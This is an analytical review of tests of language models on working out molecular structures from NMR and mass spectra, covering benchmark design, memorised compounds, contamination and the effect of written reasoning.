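The starting compounds helped the Stanford group's models more than the spectra did. This result probably overstates how much the hint helps in Kamber's test. The Stanford group trained its models on reactions that software had generated by working backwards from each product using known reaction types, so the forward step was relatively easy to guess. The reactions in Kamber's preprints are newer and less predictable. The spectra still mattered when a starting compound closely resembled the product. When similarity scores were between 0.95 and 1, the version without spectra copied a starting compound in 31.0% of its predictions, compared with 4.8% for the version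 with spectra.

Kamber fixed his choice of compounds before running any model, so he could not pick the ones Claude solved. However, he is a chemist at Anthropic, whose *Making Claude a chemist* (2026) presents the test as part of an effort to improve Claude's chemistry. Nobody independent of Anthropic has repeated the test. One of the four source preprints, on ketones with spiro rings, dates from 2025, so its compounds are the most likely to have been in the training data. Fifteen compounds from a few related families are too few for a precise success rate.

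### From raw signals to a structure

Published peak lists can make a test too easy because chemists chose which peaks to include when they already believed they knew the structure.

Espejo Morales and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the instrument's raw files, which record a fading radio signal. In their July 2026 study, a program converts the signal into a spectrum, identifies the solvent and makes a rough list of peaks. A language model receives the formula and 1D NMR data, cleans up the peak list, works out likely groups and returns up to ten candidate structures. It can use tables of typical shifts and chemistry software, but cannot browse the web or write code.

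The software checks that:

- each candidate has the given formula
- the degree of unsaturation in the model's notes is still the one implied by the formula
- the proton signals account for all the hydrogens, with some allowance for noise and for hydrogens that may not appear
- the number of distinct hydrogens and carbons in the candidate matches the spectra.

These checks eliminate many wrong structures but cannot always distinguish between isomers. Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate, for example, give the same result on all four checks, so the model still has to compare their chemical shifts.

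Espejo Morales and colleagues also gave the raw files to two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both agents had similar instructions and could write Python, but did not have the special software. The table shows how often the first candidate was correct.

| System | Teaching spectra (236 molecules) | Alberts set (15 molecules) | AstraZeneca set (34 molecules) |
|---|---|---|---|
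| Kimi K2.6 with search environment | 80.9% | 71.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with search environment | 80.4% | 66.7% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B with search environment | 55.0% | 35.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 62.3% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 55.6% | 24.4% | 6.9% |
| Graduate students | – | 66.7% | – |

GPT-5.4 in the search environment beat the newer GPT-5.5 in Codex by 18 points on the teaching spectra and 27 on the Alberts set. This is good evidence that the environment helped, but no model ran both with and without it, so the size of its effect is unknown. The choice of model clearly matters as well, since GPT-5.5 in Codex did better than GPT-5.4 in the environment on the AstraZeneca set, and Qwen3.5 did worse than GPT-5.5 on every set even with the environment.

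Besides organising the search, the environment turned the raw signal into a usable peak list, which the coding agents had to do themselves. Some of their failures may therefore have come from signal processing. Testing this would require giving the same model the same finished peak list in both settings.

Data preparation may also help explain why Claude Opus 4.7 did so much worse here than in Kamber's test, where it had clean peak lists, was allowed three candidates per attempt and did not have to specify stereochemistry. Here it started from raw files, only its first candidate counts in the table, and an answer with the wrong stereochemistry scored zero, even where ordinary NMR could not determine the right one. The molecules were also different. The model's score of 55.6% on the teaching spectra is particularly uncertain because the table gives a spread of about 30 points, although the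 text describes a single run.

Kimi K2.6 did about as well as the graduate students on the Alberts set, but a single molecule in that set changes the score by 6.7 points. The students also had infrared spectra, which the models did not have.

Kimi's lower-ranked candidates help separate generating from judging.

| Where Kimi K2.6 placed the right structure | Teaching spectra | Alberts set | AstraZeneca set |
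|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.9% | 71.1% | 20.6% |
| Second to fifth | 9.1% | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| Not in the first five | 10.0% | 22.2% | 70.9% |

Better ranking of the first five candidates could have gained at most about nine points on any of the sets. On the drug-like AstraZeneca molecules, the right structure was usually not among those five, so ranking the final list was clearly not the main difficulty. In some of these cases, Kimi may have considered the right structure earlier and rejected it.

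The reasoning traces suggest some causes. Espejo Morales and colleagues found that the model often settled on one family of molecules too early and did not revisit its first assumptions. Deciding which peaks came from the molecule was also difficult. The carbon spectrum of diltiazem, a heart drug with 22 carbons, had 29 peaks. Kimi K2.6 identified this as too many and attributed some of those near 40 ppm to the solvent. A model that wrongly attributes a peak to the molecule may spend the rest of its search trying to explain it.

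### When the model chooses its data

*MolQuest*, published in March 2026, lets the model choose which data it receives, whereas in all the tests above the researchers choose. It has 530 problems based on measured data from the supporting information of recent papers. The model starts with an unknown sample and has 14 actions for requesting data, including the formula, proton and carbon spectra, and infrared data. It decides when to stop, then submits a SMILES string and a confidence score.

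The Alibaba researchers who built it also gave each model all the data at once and asked for the structure directly. The table shows eight of the 12 models, which date from 2025. The last column gives the share of valid SMILES strings that had the right formula.

| Model | Accuracy, choosing data | Accuracy, all data at once | Right formula, all data at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.5% | 51.1% | 85.5% |
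| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.3% | 52.1% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 28.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.1% | 30.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 15.3% | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.7% | 7.4% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 11.3% | 20.6% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.4% | 6.8% | 16.4% |

Choosing the data made almost no difference on average. Across all 12 models, mean accuracy was 20.9% when they chose the data and 21.2% when they received all of it. Seven models did better when choosing and five did worse.

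Choosing which data to see gives a model no extra information, since the other version already includes all the data. The improvements must therefore come from how the model works through the problem, and *MolQuest* attributes them to dividing it into steps. Qwen3 Max's results fit this explanation. The share of its valid answers with the right formula rose from 13.7% to 48.0% when it requested the data piece by piece. A model that already reasons at length before answering has less to gain from these steps, and it can lose by stopping too soon. Kimi K2 Thinking, which lost nine points, used fewer than four rounds on average, and *MolQuest* concludes that it often answered before it had enough NMR evidence. GPT-5.2 used even fewer rounds but still improved, so stopping early cannot explain every difference.

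When Qwen3 Max, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.1 had all the data, most of their valid answers had the wrong molecular formula, which is a simple error to check for. These models either did not compare their answers with the given formula or could not count the atoms in their own SMILES strings.

The best models usually got the formula right but often submitted the wrong isomer. With all the data, about 87% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were valid and had the right formula, but only 52% were the right molecule, so roughly a third of its answers were wrong isomers. *MolQuest* records only one final structure, so these errors could mean that the model never generated the right isomer or that it did but chose another.

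The confidence scores measure judgment more directly, because a useful score is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Its error was 15.4% with all the data and 24.9% when it chose which data to use, so even its scores were a poor guide to which answers a chemist should check.

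### Ranking candidates from other software

Priessner and colleagues, most of them at AstraZeneca, used the language model only to judge candidate structures that other programs generate. The workflow starts from a chemist's guess at the structure, 1D and 2D NMR spectra, and mass data. One program breaks the guess down into starting materials and predicts what else they could form, another makes variations of the guess, and a third proposes structures from the spectra. A numerical score then ranks the candidates by how well their simulated HSQC peaks match the measured ones.

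The workflow uses language models only at the end, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares drawings of the best candidates with the spectral data and DeepSeek-R1 uses all this evidence to rerank up to five of them. Priessner and colleagues tested the workflow on 34 drug-like molecules, probably the same AstraZeneca set that Espejo Morales and colleagues used. The initial guess was correct in some runs and in others was a regioisomer of the correct molecule, with the same parts attached at different positions.

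| Spectra | Initial guess | Right structure first, numerical score | Right structure first, after DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Correct | 29 | 32 |
| Simulated | Regioisomer | 29 | 29 |
| Simulated, with two false peaks | Correct | 17 | 29 |
| Measured | Correct | 14 | 23 |
| Measured | Regioisomer | 7 | 8 |

The language model helped most when the data were imperfect. A fixed score penalises a candidate for every peak that does not match, including peaks from the solvent. A language model can give one mismatch less weight than several good matches elsewhere. In one case with false peaks, the right structure had the worst numerical score of five candidates. DeepSeek-R1 still chose it, because two of the peaks fitted its morpholine ring (a six-membered ring with one oxygen and one nitrogen) and the other candidates had different rings.

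The gain from 14 to 23 molecules applies only when the chemist's guess is already right, so this setup tests whether the system can confirm a structure. The first program always reproduces a correct guess, so the right structure is always among the candidates, though it may not be among the five that the model sees. When the guess was a regioisomer and the spectra were measured, the model added only one correct answer. The right structure was probably often missing from the candidates it received. With simulated spectra, the third program found the right structure for 33 of the 34 molecules even from a wrong guess, but it probably did much worse with measured spectra.

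Even the 23 correct answers depended on some human help. Priessner and colleagues picked the peaks in the measured spectra by hand, using the known structures, which a chemist with an unknown compound wouldn't have.

DeepSeek-R1's confidence was also of little use for spotting errors. Its first-ranked candidates had an average confidence of 0.92 when they were right and 0.87 when they were wrong. In a small side test, the model once chose a structure with a persuasive explanation over one with a better numerical match. In another published case, its reasoning includes the fact that the right candidate already ranked first in the earlier analysis, so the correct result may be partly due to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

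Part of the difficulty comes from using the same kind of data to generate draft structures and to judge them. Xue and colleagues found this with MACROS, which relied mainly on NMR data to generate its drafts, so the drafts nearly always matched that data well, whether or not they were right. The infrared match better indicated which draft was closest to the true structure, even though leaving out the infrared data reduced accuracy only slightly.

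## Mass spectra and the problem of remembered compounds

A model can name the right molecule by recognising a well-known compound instead of working out the structure from the data. Exact-match scoring gives both methods the same mark, but only working out the structure helps a chemist who has made a new compound. Tests based on tandem mass spectra show the difference most clearly.

### Recognising a compound from its formula and a few peaks

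Suppose a model receives the formula C8H10N4O2 and a tandem mass spectrum in which the selected ion has a mass of 195.09 and the strongest fragment a mass of 138.07. These values fit caffeine and appear in many papers on measuring it in drinks or blood. A model trained on such papers can write caffeine's SMILES from memory.

Isocaffeine has the same formula as caffeine, but one of its three methyl groups is on a different nitrogen. Both molecules contain the piece that breaks off to leave the 138 fragment, so this peak is poor evidence for one over the other. "Caffeine" will still almost always be the right answer, because chemists measure caffeine far more often.

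*MAD HATTER Correctly Annotates 98% of Small Molecule Tandem Mass Spectra* (Hoffmann, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) is a parody showing how far such guessing can go. Its method, Mad Hatter, chooses among all PubChem structures with the right formula, about 1,900 per test compound on average. A small neural network combines the score from a serious program, CSI:FingerID, with absurd details from each candidate's PubChem entry, such as the number of words in its description that start with "u".

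This network chose correctly for 76.4% of 127 compounds from a 2016 contest, compared with 49.6% for CSI:FingerID alone. It still chose correctly for 71.7% when Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the fragment spectra with random numbers.

The absurd details work because well-studied compounds have fuller PubChem entries, and most compounds in spectral libraries are well studied. For example, Mad Hatter uses the melting point and enters zero kelvin if PubChem lists none, which separates compounds studied in laboratories from most others. A language model doesn't use such a table, but its training text covers some compounds much more than others, which could also bias its guesses toward well-studied compounds.

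### Why fragment masses are harder to interpret than NMR shifts

A fragment peak gives only the mass of a charged piece, whereas a chemical shift reflects an atom's surroundings. A precise mass can reveal the piece's formula, but not how its atoms connect. The instrument doesn't detect the uncharged piece.

The three xylenes, benzene rings with two methyl groups in different relative positions, are a simple example. Their mass spectra are almost identical, with the strongest peak at 91, where the molecule has lost one methyl group. The remaining ion can rearrange into a ring of seven carbons, which removes the evidence of where the groups were. Carbon NMR easily distinguishes the xylenes because they give three, four and five lines.

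Asher, Stienstra and colleagues (2026) list further complications in *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. The charge can move within the ion, and the ion can break up in several competing ways. The fragments vary with the instrument and with the adduct, the ion that forms when a molecule picks up a proton, a sodium ion or another charged particle. *De Novo Molecular Generation from Mass Spectra via Many-Body Enhanced Diffusion* (2026) adds that several bonds can break together. Simple rules linking chemical groups to masses are therefore much less reliable than the corresponding rules for NMR shifts.

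### MassSpecGym and its shortcuts

MassSpecGym, released in 2024, is the main public benchmark for tandem mass spectra, with 17,556 spectra in its test set. It has three tasks: predicting a spectrum from a structure, choosing the right structure from a list of candidates, and proposing a structure without a list (*de novo* generation). To keep the test molecules unfamiliar, its designers required a distance of more than ten, measured roughly in bond changes, between every test molecule and every training molecule.

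*MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 papers that report results on the benchmark and found problems in at least 18. Some of the problems let a program succeed without interpreting the spectrum. When Liu and colleagues ignored the spectra and ranked the candidates in PubChem's default order, the right structure came first 50.0% of the time. The best valid method in their comparison, which used the spectra, reached 40.3%.

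Another program used only the formatting of the SMILES strings and picked the right answer 99.7% of the time. The right answers had kept the formatting of their original databases, while RDKit had rewritten all the wrong candidates in canonical form. Once all the strings had the same formatting, the program's accuracy fell to 8.2%.

*De novo* generation avoids these shortcuts because there is no list to choose from, but information about the test compounds can still enter through training. Most specialist generators have an encoder, which predicts a molecular fingerprint (a set of structural features) from the spectrum, and a decoder, which proposes molecules that fit the fingerprint and the formula.

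In April 2026, Bohde, Liu and colleagues reported in *FRIGID* that their generator, also called FRIGID, got 18.3% of first answers right when given the formula. According to Liu and colleagues, its encoder had trained on simulated spectra of molecules chosen because they closely resembled the test molecules. With an encoder trained without this selection, FRIGID's accuracy was 9.1%.

Its successor, MS-GPT, reached 10.2% with the same corrected encoder (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *MS-GPT*). The researchers also found that MS-GPT was more accurate on test molecules that resembled something in its training data. Specialist programs can therefore benefit from familiar compounds too, even though they are not trained on chemistry papers.

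### 50 documented and 50 undocumented compounds

In November 2026, Asher and colleagues published a direct test of how much a language model depends on what people have written about a compound. They chose 50 documented compounds from MassSpecGym's test set. Each had a common name and at least 100 linked records in PubMed, an index of biomedical literature. The 50 undocumented compounds had no linked records and only a systematic name in PubChem.

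To make the spectra comparably difficult, Asher and colleagues picked the undocumented compounds at random and paired each with a documented one of similar mass and number of peaks. The adduct matched in 48 pairs and the instrument type in 41. They did not match the collision energy, which affects how thoroughly an ion breaks up. Its median was 45 electronvolts for the documented compounds and 30 for the undocumented ones.

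Claude Opus 5 received the peaks, the molecular formula and the measurement conditions for each compound, and returned five ranked SMILES strings. An answer could be correct without matching the compound's stereochemistry. Without tools, the model's first answer was right for 26 of the 50 documented compounds and 1 of the 50 undocumented ones.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 66% for the documented compounds and up to about 11% for the undocumented ones, so the gap is much too wide to be due to chance. Accepting a correct structure anywhere among the model's five answers raised the score for documented compounds only to 54% and left the score for undocumented ones at 2%. The low score on undocumented compounds was therefore not simply a result of ranking the right structures too low.

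Some of the spectra may also have been in the training data. The PubChem pages of 31 of the 100 compounds list the strongest peaks of a tandem mass spectrum as text. Opus 5 identified 61% of these compounds and 12% of the rest. Specialist generators did about equally well on both groups, which suggests that the spectra of the 31 compounds weren't simply easier.

The model identified one of the 50 undocumented compounds, and the published percentages imply that this compound was one of the six with peaks listed on PubChem. But the model also identified 32% of the documented compounds without listed peaks, so remembered spectra cannot explain all of its successes.

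### Adding tools one at a time

Asher and colleagues then gave Opus 5 more tools in stages. An annotation tool lists the possible formulas of each fragment. A forward-prediction tool simulates the spectrum of a proposed structure, so the model can compare it with the measured one. A generator proposes structures from the spectrum. They tested three generators, FRIGID, MS-GPT and LSM-GEN, the last of which is from their own company, Matterworks. The table shows how often the first answer was right.

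| Tools | Opus 5, documented | Opus 5, undocumented | Generator alone, documented | Generator alone, undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% | – | – |
| Annotation | 62% | 2% | – | – |
| Annotation and forward prediction | 56% | 2% | – | – |
| Both, plus FRIGID | 68% | 12% | 24% | 6% |
| Both, plus MS-GPT | 86% | 26% | 48% | 18% |
| Both, plus LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% | 60% | 32% |

Annotation and forward prediction help a model check a structure, but Opus 5 hardly ever came up with the right undocumented structure itself. When a generator's candidates included the right undocumented structure, though, it ranked that structure first in 67% to 95% of cases.

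The improvement was limited because the generators often failed to propose the correct structure. For the undocumented compounds, FRIGID's candidates included it 12% of the time, MS-GPT's 36% and LSM-GEN's 40%. Opus 5 depended less on the generators for the documented compounds. With each generator, it correctly identified between 9 and 20 documented compounds whose structures the generator had not proposed, which is further evidence that it was drawing on memory.

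Opus 5 with a generator beat the same generator alone on the undocumented compounds by only three or four out of 50, which is too few to be statistically reliable. The rise from one compound to six with FRIGID isn't statistically significant either, although the larger rises with MS-GPT and LSM-GEN are.

The improvement from 52% to 62% on documented compounds may not come from the annotation tool. In all the runs with tools, the prompt included an instruction to start by writing down a guess at the compound's identity, with its name if possible. The prompt for the run without tools had no such step, so it encouraged the model less to use its memory.

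### How much of the gap comes from memory?

Asher and colleagues conclude that the model's success on documented compounds comes from memorised knowledge rather than reasoning from the spectrum. However, the generators also did worse on the undocumented compounds, by a factor of about two for LSM-GEN and four for FRIGID, so these compounds may be harder for reasons unrelated to whether a model has read about them.

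If Opus 5's accuracy had fallen by the same proportion as the generators', it would have dropped from 52% to between 13% and 28%, or about 7 to 14 of the 50 undocumented compounds. It identified only one. By this rough estimate, the added difficulty could explain much of the gap in percentage points, but not why the model failed on nearly every compound.

Even the generators' decline may be partly due to familiarity with similar molecules. Asher and colleagues found that the median Tanimoto similarity between a test compound and the closest molecule in the encoders' training data was 0.90 for documented compounds and 0.82 for undocumented ones. Chemists often make variants of well-known drugs and natural products, so a database such as PubChem contains more molecules similar to them.

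The encoders also make it harder to tell how much can be learned from an undocumented spectrum. Asher and colleagues argue that such compounds must be identifiable from their spectra alone, because the generators identified up to 32% of them. But all three generators used encoders trained on the same simulated spectra, apparently the set that Liu and colleagues criticised for including molecules selected for their similarity to test molecules. The generators, and Opus 5 with their help, could score lower on compounds that have no such lookalikes in the training data.

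The number of PubMed records for a compound is only a proxy for its coverage in a model's training data. All 100 compounds are in PubChem, and a compound with no linked papers may still appear in patents or suppliers' catalogues. If Opus 5's training data included some of the undocumented compounds, its failure on them would be more striking, but the two groups would not cleanly separate familiar from unfamiliar compounds.

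The limit on the model's output also affected the results. Without tools, Opus 5 reached its 64,000-token limit on 54% of the undocumented compounds and 32% of the documented ones, and then had to answer from an unfinished analysis. A higher limit might have helped, but the model finished within the limit on 23 undocumented compounds and got at most one right.

Asher and colleagues tested only one language model, in August 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The researchers all work for Matterworks and own shares in it, so they have a commercial interest in showing that language models need specialist generators. They do not disclose the design of LSM-GEN, so outsiders would find it hard to check the 38% result. The rise from 2% to 26% with MS-GPT, whose code is public, is better evidence that a generator helps.

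They also contrast their results with Kamber's NMR test, in which Claude Opus 4.7 solved compounds from recent preprints. The contrast is consistent with the chemistry, since mass spectral fragments reveal less than NMR shifts about how atoms connect. But the two tests used different compounds and different versions of Claude, and Kamber supplied the starting material for the harder structures. A fairer comparison would test one model on each kind of data for the same compounds.

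### Defences against contamination

Test designers have several ways to reduce or measure the effect of remembered compounds.

| Defence | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Newly published compounds | The model has read the paper that reports the structure | It may know close relatives or earlier patents |
| Generated questions | The model has memorised the question with its answer | It may know the compound |
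| Private test sets | The model has trained on published test questions | The compounds may be public, and outsiders cannot check the test |
| Splits by structure | A specialist model has trained on the test compounds or close relatives | The method requires access to the training data |
| Splits by documentation | A high average hides failure on little-known compounds | The groups may also differ in difficulty |

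Newly published compounds best prevent a model from recalling the answer, but only if the model's training data predate the publication. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the spectra from the 2016 contest later entered two public libraries, so the training data of any program trained on either library include the answers.

A test needs new compounds as well as new measurements. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, almost all the compounds in a new spectral library are usually in other libraries already. Simulated spectra cause the same problem. Bohde and colleagues found more than 10% of MassSpecGym's test set in a collection of simulated spectra that other researchers had used for training.

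Generated questions work well when the answer, such as the number of bonds between two particular atoms, is unlikely to appear in any text. They work less well for structure determination. A program can simulate a new spectrum of caffeine or write caffeine as a randomised SMILES string, but caffeine is still a familiar compound. To avoid familiar compounds, the program would also have to invent the molecule, and the test would then depend on how accurately the program could simulate its spectrum.

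Keeping the answers secret does not prevent guesses based on popularity. Entrants in the 2016 contest didn't know the answers. In the category that allowed extra information, the best entry identified 70% of the compounds. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that Mad Hatter would have won with 76%.

Libraries have become harder to split by structure as they have grown. MassSpecGym treats two molecules as near if they are less than ten bond changes apart. If molecule A is near B and B is near C, all three must go into the same set, even if A and C are very different. With enough molecules, such chains connect almost all of them.

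Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, applied this rule to 227,690 molecules, about eight times as many as its designers had used. A single group contained 95.5% of them, which left at most 4.5% for testing. The leftover molecules were also unusually heavy, because ten bond changes are a larger part of a small molecule than of a large one. A low score on such a test set could reflect the molecules' size as much as their unfamiliar structures.

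Developers rarely disclose the training data of large language models, so outsiders cannot split those data by structure. They can still split a test set by documentation, as Asher and colleagues did, or check whether a model needs the spectrum. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing every spectrum with the same constant value and confirming that accuracy falls. No run in the tool comparison included this check. Giving Opus 5 only the formulas of the 50 documented compounds would show how many of its 26 correct answers it could produce without the fragments.

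## What written reasoning adds

Claude Opus 5 could write up to 64,000 tokens about each mass spectrum before answering, but identified only one of the 50 undocumented compounds. On ChemIQ, models that reasoned in writing solved more than half of the questions, while models that answered immediately solved almost none. How much of that difference can be attributed to the written reasoning depends on which conditions the test compares.

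### Three conditions

A language model can answer at once, reason in writing because the prompt asks it to (zero-shot chain-of-thought), or reason in writing because its developers trained it to. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues prompted models with a few worked examples that included the reasoning. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could improve answers without any examples. Models trained to reason in writing, called reasoning models, appeared in late 2024.

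Models asked for only the answer do not always give it immediately. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 models with downloadable weights, mainly on mathematics and logic. Even when the prompt strictly forbade any working, the models wrote long answers a third of the time. The researchers therefore also forced immediate answers by writing the start of the answer for the model and stopping it after 16 more tokens.

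The two baselines can give very different results. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought prompting on competition mathematics when Ariel and colleagues compared it with the answers they had merely requested. Compared with forced answers, it gained 16.0 points. The model had answered 79% of the questions at length despite the request, so the requested baseline already contained most of the benefit. Ariel and colleagues estimate the effect like this:

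gain over requested answers ≈ gain over forced answers × (1 − w)

Here w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max, w is 0.79, which gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4, close to the measured 2.7. If w is 1, a chain-of-thought prompt appears to add nothing, even if written reasoning helps a lot.

### How intermediate text can help or harm

A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it answers a counting question with only a number, it has to do all the counting within that computation. Writing out its reasoning gives it more steps and a place to store partial results. In the summary of its reasoning on one of ChemIQ's carbon-counting questions, o3-mini splits the molecule into three parts with 8, 9 and 6 carbons and adds them to get 23, the correct answer.

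A stored result can also guide the choice of structure. Take C19H19N3O3, the large molecule that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved from 2D NMR data. Its degree of unsaturation is:

(2 × 19 + 2 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 12

The molecule's 12 degrees of unsaturation appear at the start of Gemini's reasoning summary and again later. Two benzene rings account for eight and three carbonyl groups for three, which leaves one. That one must come from another ring or double bond, and the molecule does have a third ring, fused to one of the benzene rings.

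Writing down an intermediate result can also do harm if the result is wrong. If the model had written 11 degrees of unsaturation instead of 12, the benzene rings and carbonyl groups would have accounted for all of them, and it would have had no reason to look for a third ring. The model can check what it wrote, but nothing ensures that it does.

Long reasoning can also prevent an answer. For the published version of ChemIQ, Runcie and colleagues sent o3-mini 3,264 prompts at its highest reasoning setting and at first received responses to only 55.2%. After retrying the failed prompts up to two more times, they had responses to 90.3%. Most of the failures were in atom mapping and 2D NMR, which required the most reasoning, which suggests that the model again ran out of space.

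When a model already does a task well, written reasoning may mainly add chances to make mistakes. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on letters and strings. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with its reasoning mode off and 81.9% with it on. Reasoning helped a great deal on a task that looks similar, counting carbons in a SMILES string. On ChemIQ's carbon-counting questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct 2% of the time with reasoning off and 42% of the time with an allowance of 1,024 tokens. The likely reason for the difference is that Gemini 2.5 Flash got so few answers right without reasoning that new mistakes could hardly lower its score.

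### Prompts that ask for steps

In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting did worse on MolPuzzle than their plain zero-shot setting, but they gave no figures. This is weak evidence against chain-of-thought, because the plain setting had solved only about three of the 217 puzzles, and solving even one fewer would fit their description. The result is also no evidence that immediate answers are better, since in the plain setting GPT-4o still built each molecule over several rounds and wrote down the intermediate structures.

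*NMR-Challenge for LLMs* (Sharlin, Agbere and colleagues, 2025) is a more thorough test of prompts. It uses 115 problems from a teaching website, of which 53 are easy, 38 moderate and 24 hard. Ethyl acetate is one of them. Sharlin and colleagues turned the measured spectra into peak lists and asked for the compound's name, which they converted to SMILES themselves, so models lost no marks for badly written SMILES. They compared five prompts:

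1. a base prompt with minimal instructions
2. a standard chain-of-thought prompt
3. chain-of-thought with advice on strategy, such as ranking hypotheses and checking the formula
4. chain-of-thought with about a page of NMR knowledge from an expert
5. chain-of-thought with both the advice and the knowledge.

No prompt was consistently better than the others. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on the moderate problems with the standard chain-of-thought prompt than with the base prompt. The data made much more difference than the prompt. The table shows approximate scores, averaged over the prompts and other settings.

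| Model | Released | Proton NMR only | Proton NMR and formula | Proton NMR, carbon NMR and formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 2% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4% | 26% | 29% |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 4% | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 9% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14% | 55% | 60% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 16% | 68% | 72% |
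| o1 | December 2024 | 25% | 75% | 79% |

The five prompts show that detailed instructions did not improve on the reasoning the models wrote anyway. Written reasoning may still help with NMR problems, because the base prompt left the models free to reason in writing, and most of them probably did. When Ariel and colleagues gave their 29 models school mathematics problems without mentioning working, practically every answer was long. With w near 1, their formula predicts almost no gain from a chain-of-thought prompt.

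The page of NMR knowledge, by contrast, could give a model facts that it lacked and so could not write down itself. The page made no consistent difference, so the models either already knew the typical shifts or could not use them well.

Training for reasoning seems to matter more than prompting, since o1 and o3-mini had the highest scores, but it isn't the only factor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no separate reasoning mode, scored far above o1-mini, a small reasoning model that may have known less chemistry. (Sharlin and colleagues count Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a reasoning model, along with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also had no separate reasoning mode.) o3-mini's three reasoning settings allow a fairer comparison, and its scores rose with each higher setting under all five prompts.

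The wrong answers suggest that the reasoning models were better at keeping to the molecular formula in the prompt. With proton and carbon data, GPT-4o gave at least one wrong answer to 98 of the 115 problems, and in 60 of these its most common wrong answer did not match the formula. o1 gave at least one wrong answer to 47 problems, and its most common wrong answer did not match the formula in 7 of them. Sharlin and colleagues had told the models to keep to the formula, so GPT-4o either skipped the check or miscounted the atoms. Most of o1's remaining mistakes were isomers of the right molecule. Some had an ester group the wrong way round, which would turn ethyl acetate into methyl propanoate.

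Sharlin and colleagues also gave problems from the set to 140 undergraduates who had about two months' experience with NMR, and encouraged them to spend around 15 minutes on each. The top quarter of the students beat GPT-4o by 24 points on the easy problems, 33 on the moderate ones and 29 on the hard ones, but o1 beat the same students by 13, 14 and 19 points respectively.

The students worked from images of annotated spectra and the models from peak lists, so the conditions were not identical. Sharlin and colleagues also chose the top quarter of students by their results on these same problems, which favours the students because the group includes some who were lucky with their problems or guesses. o1's lead over equally able students might therefore be larger on new problems. All seven models are now old, and o1 was already close to the benchmark's ceiling.

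### A chemist's procedure as a prompt

*How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) tested four models from 2024 on MassSpecGym, giving them the molecular formula with each spectrum. The prompt set out a chemist's whole procedure, telling the models to calculate the degree of unsaturation, identify the main peaks, work out which neutral pieces broke off, fit the fragments together and propose ten SMILES strings.

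| Share of spectra | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the required format | 99.96% | 81.2% | 51.1% | 2.2% |
| Valid SMILES | 93.7% | 75.4% | 38.1% | 1.4% |
| Right degree of unsaturation | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Right formula | 0% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Right molecule among ten | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models could write valid molecules but could not connect their reasoning to the right structure. In their published sample answer, for the small amine C4H11N, the reasoning includes diethylamine and sec-butylamine as possible isomers, but neither is among the ten proposals. Three of the proposals repeat molecules already on the list, and two have five carbons instead of four.

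The prompt may also have caused some errors. Its formula for the degree of unsaturation, C − H/2 + N/2 + 1, leaves out halogens. For chlorobenzene, C6H5Cl, it gives 4.5 instead of 4, so a model that followed the instruction would start with the wrong value.

The zeros are hard to interpret for two reasons. Every run used the five-step prompt, so we can't tell what effect the steps had. The scores are also lower than difficulty alone would explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified more than half of the molecules in the NMR problems when it had the formula, so it must have matched the formula at least that often. The MassSpecGym molecules are generally larger, but a fall to zero is still surprising. It is also odd that four models of such different ability all got the degree of unsaturation right about 4% of the time. The scoring may have compared the answers with the wrong reference molecules,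 which would produce a similar pattern.

### ChemIQ with different amounts of reasoning

ChemIQ comes closer to a true comparison of written reasoning with immediate answers. The three non-reasoning models scored between 3% and 7%, and the three reasoning models scored between 50% and 57% at their highest settings. The published example prompts for every kind of question contain the instruction "Do not write any comments". GPT-4o must have followed it, because it used an average of two tokens on each counting question and about 13 on each small NMR problem, roughly the length of the answer.

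Runcie and colleagues did not ask these models to reason in writing, so the low scores reflect immediate answers and do not show how the models would have done with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. They used one simple prompt format for each type of question and left other prompts to future work.

The gap between the two groups also depends on how the researchers collected the answers. DeepSeek-R1 often did not follow the required format, and its score rose from 23.5% to 50.2% after software extracted its answers.

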